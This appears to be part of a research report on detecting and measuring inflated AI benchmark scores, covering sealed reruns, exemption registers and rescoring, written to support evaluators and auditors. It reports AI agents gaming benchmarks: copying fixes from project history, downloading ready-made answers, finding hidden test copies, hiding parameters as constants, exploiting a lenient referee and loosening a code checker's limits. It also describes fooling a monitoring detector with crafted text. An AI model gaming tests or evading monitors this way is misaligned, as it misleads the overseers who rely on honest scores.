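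### Measuring inflation with a paired rerun

Shao and colleagues estimate inflation only when they have a defensible value for the score without the shortcut. They take that value from a rerun after a repair, an ablation that removes the shortcut, a paired comparison by the benchmark's makers, or runs on the same tasks that did not use the shortcut. If they have no such value, they report the shortcut without estimating the inflation.

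These comparisons aren't equally reliable. On Frontier Science, answers that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average and the rest scored 0.403, a gap of 0.447. But the researchers did not choose which runs found the paper. Runs that missed it may have been weaker in other ways, so the gap may overstate how much finding the paper raised scores. A sealed rerun avoids this by giving the system every task under both conditions.

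Suppose the benchmark in the forty-week example has 500 tasks. In week 40 the model passes 350 of them in the ordinary test and 300 in a sealed rerun.

| | Passes when sealed | Fails when sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes when open | 290 | 60 |
| Fails when open | 10 | 140 |

Only the 70 tasks with different results tell the developer anything about the effect of sealing. If sealing made no difference, about 35 should have changed in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

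*z* = (60 − 10) / √(60 + 10) ≈ 6.0

Chance alone produces a *z* of 2 or more about 2 percent of the time, and almost never produces a *z* of 6. The estimated inflation is 10 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 13. If the developer compared only the totals instead of pairing the results by task, *z* would be 3.3, so keeping the results for individual tasks makes the test much more sensitive.

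A high *z* shows that sealing lowered the score, but this could be because the model lost access to legitimate documentation. The developer should therefore read the 60 trajectories that passed only when the test was open. Around 10 of them probably passed by luck. If most of the others copied an answer, gaming explains the drop.

### How often to rerun

Inflation that grows by 0.25 points a week adds 1.25 passes a week on 500 tasks. Suppose that chance alone makes 10 tasks pass only when open and another 10 pass only when sealed. After *t* weeks, the expected result is

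*z* = 1.25*t* / √(20 + 1.25*t*)

The expected *z* reaches 2 after about 9 weeks and 3 after about 15. A single rerun in week 9 has only an even chance of giving a *z* above 2, because noise can move the result either way. By week 15 the chance is about 84 percent, so a developer who uses 2 as the limit should rerun the test about every 15 weeks. If the first rerun misses the gaming, the next one, in week 30, will almost certainly detect it, because the expected *z* is then 5. Three sealed reruns in forty weeks would add less than 10 percent to the cost of the weekly tests.

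A background of 20 changed results is optimistic. When Kouremetis and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task, made under different instructions and without cheating, the result changed 18.9 percent of the time. On 500 tasks that would be about 95 changes, close to the noise assumed in the forty-week example. The table shows how noise and the number of tasks affect the waiting time.

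| Tasks | Results that change by chance | Weeks until *z* = 2 | Weeks until *z* = 3 | Inflation when *z* = 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9 | 15 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 95 | 17 | 27 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 26 | 48 | 12.0 |

Averaging four runs of the test under each condition would reduce the noise in the second row to about the level in the first. Rerunning only 100 tasks saves money but can miss almost a year of slow gaming.

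To set the time between audits, the developer can divide the smallest inflation a rerun can reliably detect by the rate at which inflation grows. The developer does not know that rate, but inflation is unlikely to grow faster than the score unless ability is falling. In the example, the score rises by 0.5 points a week. If all of that rise could be gaming, inflation would reach the 3.7-point detection limit in about seven and a half weeks, so the developer should rerun the test that often.

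SWE-Bench Pro scores rise about seven points a month, so the same rule would require a rerun roughly every two weeks or, in practice, for every new model. Shao and colleagues also recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change.

### Checking the seal

A sealed rerun underestimates inflation if the agent can still reach the answers some other way. Luo and colleagues tested three repairs by replaying the recorded trick after each one, then letting agents try the task again from scratch.

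The first task came from SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent had copied the fix from the project's history. A configuration file also named the fix, but the harness never used that part, so editing it would have had no effect. The repair had to remove the fix from the environment where the agent ran. After that, the recorded command failed, and the agent passed honestly in new attempts.

The second task asked agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded a ready-made description from a different place, so blocking one address would not have been enough. With all outside network access blocked, Claude Fable 5 passed once in three attempts and the other models never passed. That one pass shows that the task can be solved without downloading a description.

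In the third case, the repair blocked the recorded route through the project's history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. Replaying the route failed as intended, so the repair seemed to have worked, but in one of seven new attempts an agent found the copy. Luo and colleagues removed it, and in a further round no agent reached the hidden material and one solved the task honestly.

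Replaying the old trick therefore shows only that one route is closed. New attempts can find other routes, but an auditor may need to run many. If agents find a leftover copy in one attempt out of seven, an auditor needs about 20 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. Luo and colleagues ran far fewer after their final repairs, and they present the results as a demonstration on three tasks, not as proof that the tasks are now secure.

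### Fresh tasks and an old model

Fresh tasks can reveal memorised answers and overfitting from a long search against a fixed set of tasks, both of which a sealed rerun misses. If a model scores 70 on the old tasks and 62 on new ones, it may have memorised some answers, but the new tasks may also be harder. Running an older model on both sets, ideally one trained before the old tasks became public, can help separate these explanations. If its score also drops by about 8 points, the new tasks are probably harder. If its score stays the same, memorisation or overfitting is more likely.

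New tasks don't necessarily remove old shortcuts. Shao and colleagues point out that a refreshed benchmark can leak answers the same way as before, for example if someone adds newer bugs but leaves the fixes in each project's history. Keeping tasks private doesn't fix a weak grader either. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a hacking test, includes some unpublished tasks. Agents still passed by cheating in 4.8 percent of the logs, the highest rate among the three benchmarks in CAISI's summary, because they could satisfy the grader without using the intended software flaw.

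Rerunning the old model also checks the test itself. The model's abilities are fixed, so if it scored 50 at the start of the forty weeks and scores 55 now, something in the tasks, harness or time limits has probably changed. New leaks on the web could also raise its score. A developer could use this check to detect the slow grading fault described above, which a sealed rerun would miss.

Even if the old model's score is stable, the new model may use shortcuts that the old one never found. In Cursor's tests, for example, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score a great deal but Opus 4.6's hardly at all. The developer also needs an unchanging copy of the old model, which is easier to guarantee with downloadable weights than with a model that another company runs.

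### Safeguards between audits

Some safeguards can operate all the time. Terminal-Bench now requires anyone who submits a score to its 2.0 leaderboard to provide the trajectories of all passing attempts. An AI judge reads every trajectory, and an attempt that exploited a loophole scores zero. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The organisers remove the whole submission if the submitters altered the benchmark to help their agent or gave the agent information about specific tasks.

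The organisers adopted these rules after several incidents. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. Another had uploaded the test files with its agent, which it said was an accident.

ForgeCode, a third case, led the leaderboard with 81.8 percent when Stein and colleagues examined 364 of its trajectories. On two tasks, a file of instructions for the agent contained the exact answers. Stein and colleagues replaced the result of every attempt that referred to such a file with that of the next-best submission using the same model. This lowered ForgeCode's score to 71.7 percent and its rank to 14th. The correction may be too large, since the file clearly contained the answers on only two tasks. Stein and colleagues accuse the developers of secretly supplying the answers, but according to Terminal-Bench, the agent downloaded solutions from the internet and wrote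 them into the file.

Both Stein and colleagues and Liu needed published logs to do this work. But publishing logs doesn't ensure that anyone will audit them. HAL's errors remained until an outsider checked its files. Its maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard, though the archived numbers are unchanged.

Publishing the judge, as Terminal-Bench plans to do, lets honest submitters check their work in advance, but it also lets dishonest ones adjust their agents until the judge flags nothing. Stein and colleagues showed that knowing how a detector works can be enough to defeat it. By adding specially chosen text to each transcript, they cut their own detector's average precision on hidden misuse campaigns from 0.10 to 0.01. Detecting misuse campaigns is a different problem from detecting benchmark cheating, but the result suggests keeping at least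 one check private.

Developers don't always do these checks themselves. Kouremetis and colleagues read the published reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluated hacking skills, and none of those four reported checking the results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from the coding scores of Opus 4.7, but it did not report doing the same for its cybersecurity tests.

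Outside auditors can fill some of this gap. AISI has people review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and also uses an AI monitor. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitor detected attempted cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of each model's 475 runs. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results. It also warns that this review slows its work, and that outside evaluators may not have time for it if developers release models faster.

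## How do you measure what exemptions add to a score?

Laboratories create some of the shortcuts that auditors find by granting exemptions, such as a longer time limit or an allowed website. An exemption usually starts as a sensible answer to a practical problem. To measure what it adds to the score, evaluators have to remove it and score the system again. If there are several exemptions, the result depends on which ones they remove together.

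### Why exemptions accumulate

Suppose a server is slow one week, so an engineer raises the time limit from 60 to 90 minutes. A month later some tasks fail because the agent can't install a library, and someone allows access to a package site. Then a software update breaks the tests for a few tasks, and someone skips them. Each change has a good reason and affects few tasks, so none of them looks like gaming. When the laboratory replaces the slow server, nobody has much reason to restore the old limit, since that takes work and can only lower the score. The list of exemptions tends to grow, much as the share of exempt pupils did in Florida.

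The effect of a single small exemption is also very hard to measure. Suppose it adds 0.3 points, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the forty-week example. Evaluators would need about 180 runs with the exemption and 180 without it before the effect reached two standard errors. Twenty such exemptions would add 6 points if their effects add up, and evaluators could probably detect that with a single pair of runs.

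The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, varied between 74 and 80 percent depending on how the test was set up. Epoch AI, which made the comparison, warns that many small setup choices add up and that evaluators rarely disclose them.

AI agents can add exemptions too. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a developer who let a coding agent ignore a code checker's warnings if it wrote down a reason, and raise the checker's limits slightly when a repair seemed unnecessary. The agent often raised the limit on function complexity, although it suggested good simplifications when the developer pressed it. It raised no other limit so freely, and this was the one the developer had forgotten to say should be raised only rarely. The developer found that the agent's exceptions were a good place to start a code review. The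 experiment concerned code quality, but an agent that maintains a test harness could presumably add exemptions in the same way.

### A register of exemptions

A laboratory can make its exemptions easy to review by keeping them in one dated list. Here is an invented example with three entries.

| | Exemption | Reason | Added | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allow a package site | Agents need to install libraries | 3 March | Harness engineer | 3 June |
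| B | Allow a documentation site | Agents need the manuals | 14 April | Evaluation lead | 14 July |
| C | Skip 25 tasks | They always fail | 20 May | Server engineer | 20 August |

The date in each register entry lets a reader match the exemption to a point on the score curve. The owner has to defend the exemption, and the standard rule returns on the expiry date unless the owner gives a new reason to renew it. Each entry should also list the affected tasks, and each exemption should have its own switch in the harness so that evaluators can turn it off for a rerun. The harness can then block any score produced with a departure from the standard rules that the register does not list.

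Epoch AI publishes a change log for SWE-bench Verified that comes close to this. Each entry gives the date, the version number and whether Epoch expects the change to affect scores. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It gave the benchmark a new major version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph, so that gains from the new setup would not look like progress. The log's entries don't list owners or expiry dates. Epoch describes its 16 skipped tasks elsewhere on the page but doesn't say when it began skipping them.

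### Removing exemptions that overlap

Suppose the three exemptions in the register apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. The package site and the documentation site both carry later releases of the software under repair. Those releases contain the fixes for 20 tasks that the agent cannot solve honestly, and the agent can find them with access to either site. The agent would fail all 25 tasks that exemption C skips.

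| Exemptions in force | Passes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 500 | 60.0% |
| A, B or both | 320 | 500 | 64.0% |
| C only | 300 | 475 | 63.2% |
| C with A, B or both | 320 | 475 | 67.4% |

The reported score is 67.4 percent, and the three exemptions together add 7.4 points.

An ablation that removes one exemption at a time, restoring it before removing the next, would understate what the exemptions add. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the score, because the agent can still get the fixes through the other. Removing only C lowers the score to 64.0 percent. The evaluators would conclude that A and B are harmless and that exemptions add only 3.4 points, less than half of the true figure.

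Starting from the strict rules and adding each exemption on its own gives an error in the other direction. A adds 4.0 points, B adds 4.0 and C adds 3.2. The total, 11.2, is too high because this method counts 20 passes twice. Removing all three exemptions at once gives the correct total and takes only one rerun.

Adding exemptions one at a time reveals that A and B each open a leak. But it would miss two exemptions that only work together, such as an allowed website and a time limit long enough for the agent to search it. Removing exemptions one at a time would find that pair, because removing either one would eliminate the whole gain. Evaluators who use both methods will detect both kinds of pair.

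### Dividing the total between exemptions

Once evaluators know the total, they may want to divide it among the exemptions. A standard method comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The evaluators add the exemptions to the strict test one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the score rises at each step. They then average each exemption's increases across all the orders.

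| Order of adding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4.0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| A, C, B | 4.0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| C, A, B | 4.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

In each order, the site that comes first gets all the credit for the leak, so the two sites share it equally across all six orders. Before rounding, the shares add up to the full 7.4 points.

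An exemption's Shapley share does not predict how much the score would change if the laboratory removed only that exemption. A's share is 2.0 points, but removing A alone does not change the score. The shares also depend on how the register divides exemptions into entries. If a third allowed site opened the same leak, each site's share would be about 1.4 points, so each would look less important even though the leak was the same size.

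Grouping exemptions by what they open avoids this problem. If A and B form one group, called "outside websites", the evaluators need only two runs of all 500 tasks, one with the sites open and one with them closed. They can score each run with and without the 25 tasks that C skips. The websites then account for 4.1 points and C for 3.3.

Unless evaluators group the exemptions, the full calculation soon takes too many runs, since three exemptions have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024. Evaluators can instead add the exemptions one at a time in a sample of random orders. With ten exemptions, each order takes nine new runs, because all orders share the first run, under the strict test, and the last, with every exemption in force. Twenty random orders would take about 180 runs, and with the noise assumed above, each exemption's share would still be uncertain by about half a point. That many runs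 may be practical for a short test or when evaluators can recalculate scores from stored results, but hardly for an agent benchmark that takes days to run. Removing all the exemptions at once takes one rerun however long the register is, so a laboratory can do that for every release and divide up the total only when it is large.

### Why old results are a poor substitute

Comparing existing scores with and without each change takes fewer resources. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) did this for an OpenAI contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Over six weeks, the best verified score improved by 0.166, from 1.2244 to 1.058, although individual techniques rarely improved it by more than 1 percent.

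For each of 84 techniques, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average score of the submissions that used it with the average of those that did not. The top technique appeared to be worth 0.180, more than the entire improvement in score. Together with the next two, at 0.159 and 0.155, it appeared to account for three times that improvement. Techniques introduced late mostly appeared in submissions that had already adopted everyone else's improvements, so the differences in average score also included the effects of those improvements.

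When Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared only the 429 strongest submissions, most of the apparent gains shrank to about zero or became slightly negative. The top technique, which combines the model's predictions with counts of short sequences in the text, kept a gain of 0.080. Contestants usually changed several things at once, so even that gain can't be attributed to the technique alone. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that only rerunning submissions with one technique switched on or off would show its effect.

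Exemptions that arrive at different times and then stay in force would produce the same bias. One of the contest's largest early gains came from a change in scoring. The original method cut the text into separate blocks, so the model had to predict the start of each block with almost no context. Scoring with overlapping blocks gave it at least 960 tokens of context for each prediction and improved the result by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total gain, without changing the model. The correction was legitimate, but readers of the score curve need to know when it happened.

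### When stored attempts are enough

Evaluators can often measure an exemption without running the agent again, as long as the laboratory has kept its trajectories and outputs.

| Exemption | Can evaluators rescore stored attempts? |
|---|---|
| Skipped tasks | Yes, if the agent attempted them. If not, they need to run only those tasks. |
| Looser tolerance or more lenient grader | Yes, if the laboratory kept the agent's outputs. |
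| Extra attempts at each task | Yes, by counting only the first attempt. |
| Longer time limit | Partly. They can fail attempts that ran past the standard limit, but the agent might have worked faster if it had known about it. |
| Allowed website or extra tool | No. Without it, the agent might have solved the task another way. |

Before changing any rule, evaluators should rescore the old attempts under the old rules and check that the result matches the published score. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a change in the grading software for the effect of an exemption.

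*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an example of how much rescoring can reveal. The Infinity Machine is a system of AI agents that search for solutions to research problems. In one task, the agents looked for planets and other undiscovered objects in brightness records from a space telescope, and a program called a referee gave points for each claim it accepted. The first referee was so lenient that it accepted "transits" (dips in brightness as a planet passes in front of a star) that were 500 to 1,200 percent deep, although a planet cannot block more than 100 percent of a star's light. When Ganesan rescored the same claims with a stricter referee, the score fell from 94.5 to 30.5.

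Rescoring shows what the old claims were worth under the new rules, but not how agents would behave under those rules. In the next session, an agent noticed that the new referee didn't cap points for certain rare events and submitted 279 such events. Evaluators therefore need a new run whenever agents can see the score or the rules and adapt to them.

Storing the verifier's raw measurements lets researchers correct a mistake in the scoring scale without running new evaluations. Ganesan's system does this for a chip-design task, where one evaluation takes 10 to 12 minutes. It recalculates the score from the saved measurements each time it needs one.

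When an evaluator skips tasks, another group's results may be enough to estimate the effect on the score. Epoch AI looked up GPT-5 Mini's results on a public leaderboard that included the 16 tasks Epoch skips. Leaving them out changed the score from 59.9 to 59.8 percent. The effect could reach 3.2 points for a model that failed all 16 and solved everything else, but systems on that leaderboard had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

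### OpenAI's 23 missing tasks

OpenAI skipped 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and, at first, disclosed the exemption unusually well. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* names all 23 tasks and gives two scores. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6 percent of the tasks that ran, or 52.1 percent of all 500 if the skipped tasks count as failures.

A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed the same 23 tasks as omitted but gave only the score that excludes them, 74.9 percent. Counting them as failures would have made it about 71.5. The exemption's largest possible effect had grown from 2.5 to 3.4 points, because excluding failed tasks raises a high score more than a low one. The same exemption could therefore account for up to 0.9 points of the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

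Comparisons with other companies were even less reliable. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks and later models on all 500. If GPT-5 led a model tested on the full set by two or three points in August 2025, the entire lead might have come from the tasks missing from GPT-5's test.

In September OpenAI announced that it had fixed the problem and would report results on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score as 72.8 percent, 2.1 points below the original. The drop is consistent with GPT-5 solving about 7 of the 23 missing tasks. But two runs of the same system can easily differ by 2 points, and OpenAI may also have changed other parts of its setup.

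### Time limits and uncounted numbers

The company OpenBlock entered its agent OB-1 in the original Terminal-Bench leaderboard with altered time limits. According to Terminal-Bench, OpenBlock said it had not known this was cheating, and it soon resubmitted. The organisers do not give the scores before and after, so the effect of the extra time is unknown. They now ban such changes and enforce the ban with automatic checks for altered settings, which would catch a changed time limit more reliably than a person reading trajectories would.

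The exemption in another of Ganesan's tasks was a gap in the rule for counting parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network does. The goal was to build a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that could add two ten-digit numbers using as few parameters as possible. An agent first built a correct network with 5 parameters. In the next session, which took two and a half minutes, the agents reduced the count to 1.

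The agents had written four of the five numbers into the program as fixed constants, which the rule did not count. The network still needed all of them to add correctly. Ganesan then adopted a stricter rule that counts any constant acting as a parameter, and the parameter count went back to 5. The agents themselves had warned that a reviewer might see the constants as hidden parameters.

Even the strict rule requires some judgment. The 5-parameter network also uses a repeating wave with a period of 11 to track the digits' positions, and Ganesan does not count the period as a parameter. This is defensible, since networks of this kind often use fixed waves for position, but someone else might well count it and get 6.

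### One set of attempts, three results

METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depends heavily on how METR scores cheated attempts. The estimate is 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counts them as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest figure, if it counts them as successes.

The estimate is so sensitive because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If the model gets credit for enough of those, nothing in the data shows where its ability ends.

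Counting every cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting them all as successes assumes that it could have solved every one. The true number is probably somewhere in between, and rescoring the same attempts can't determine it. Running the affected tasks again with the shortcuts closed would narrow the range. METR instead used OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

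### Do long chains of exemptions occur?

None of these cases shows exemptions building up over many steps with a measured effect on the final score. OpenAI's list stayed the same until the company removed it, OpenBlock changed one kind of setting, and the gap in Ganesan's counting rule lasted one session. The steady accumulation described at the start of this section is plausible, but the evidence for it in AI testing is indirect.

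The closest example comes from the Parameter Golf contest, which received more than 2,000 submissions. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that many entries were small changes to existing top scorers. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other contestants' AI agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. OpenAI does not say how much these chains of invalid entries improved the scores. It reproduced every record on the main leaderboard, which should have kept most invalid entries off it.

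The organisers also changed the rules during the contest. In *Return to the Competition*, anthonymaio describes losing a score of 0.9642 when they retroactively banned one technique on the day he published an article about it. After such a ban, organisers have to rescore or remove every entry that used the technique, including later ones that inherited it. A record of which permissions each entry relied on would make this much easier.

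### Exemptions that correct a fault

Removing every exemption can make a score less accurate. If a task's tests reject correct solutions, those solutions count as failures in the strict score, and skipping the task corrects that error.

Such repairs can raise scores substantially. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen tasks from the original benchmark for faults. Agentless, the best open-source scaffold, scored 16 percent on the original and twice that on the screened tasks. That gain is larger than the 14.1 points Opus 4.8 lost on SWE-Bench Pro when Jain blocked it from looking up answers. Part of the gain may have come from discarding tasks that were hard as well as faulty.

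Someone therefore has to judge each exemption separately. In the invented register, the reason for skipping 25 tasks is that they always fail, but that would also be true of tasks that are just hard. A simple check is to submit the human programmer's original fix. If it fails too, the task is broken in this harness and skipping it is fair. If it passes, the task can be solved, but its tests may still reject other correct solutions, so a reviewer should read some of the agent's failed attempts.

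Suppose the check shows that 15 of the 25 tasks are broken and 10 are only hard. Without the two websites, the agent's score on the remaining 485 tasks is 300 out of 485, or 61.9 percent. The laboratory should report this figure with the strict score of 60.0 and the original 67.4, so that readers who disagree with its judgment can use another score. If the judgment is right, inflation was 5.5 points rather than 7.4.

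The websites need a different solution, because agents may have to install libraries and read manuals. Blocking both sites could make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise solve honestly. The laboratory could instead provide copies of the packages and manuals from before the bugs were fixed, which would give agents the legitimate help without giving them the fixes.

OpenAI handled a faulty grader in a similar way. It found that the standard AI grader for MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, often marked answers wrongly, and it published GPT-4.1's score with that grader (38.3 percent) and with a better one (46.2 percent). For GPT-5 it gave only the score with the better grader, 69.6 percent, but listed GPT-4.1's 46.2 percent beside it. Readers could see that GPT-5 scored 23.4 points higher than GPT-4.1 with the same grader. Comparing GPT-5's score with GPT-4.1's score from the standard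 grader would have suggested a gain of 31.3 points.

Whoever judges an exemption should do so before learning how it affects the score, just as physicists hide their results from themselves to avoid bias. Reviewers should also look for faults that raise scores. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lenient. Correcting only the faults found that way would raise scores, even if every correction were right. To find the lenient tests, reviewers have to examine tasks that the model passed.
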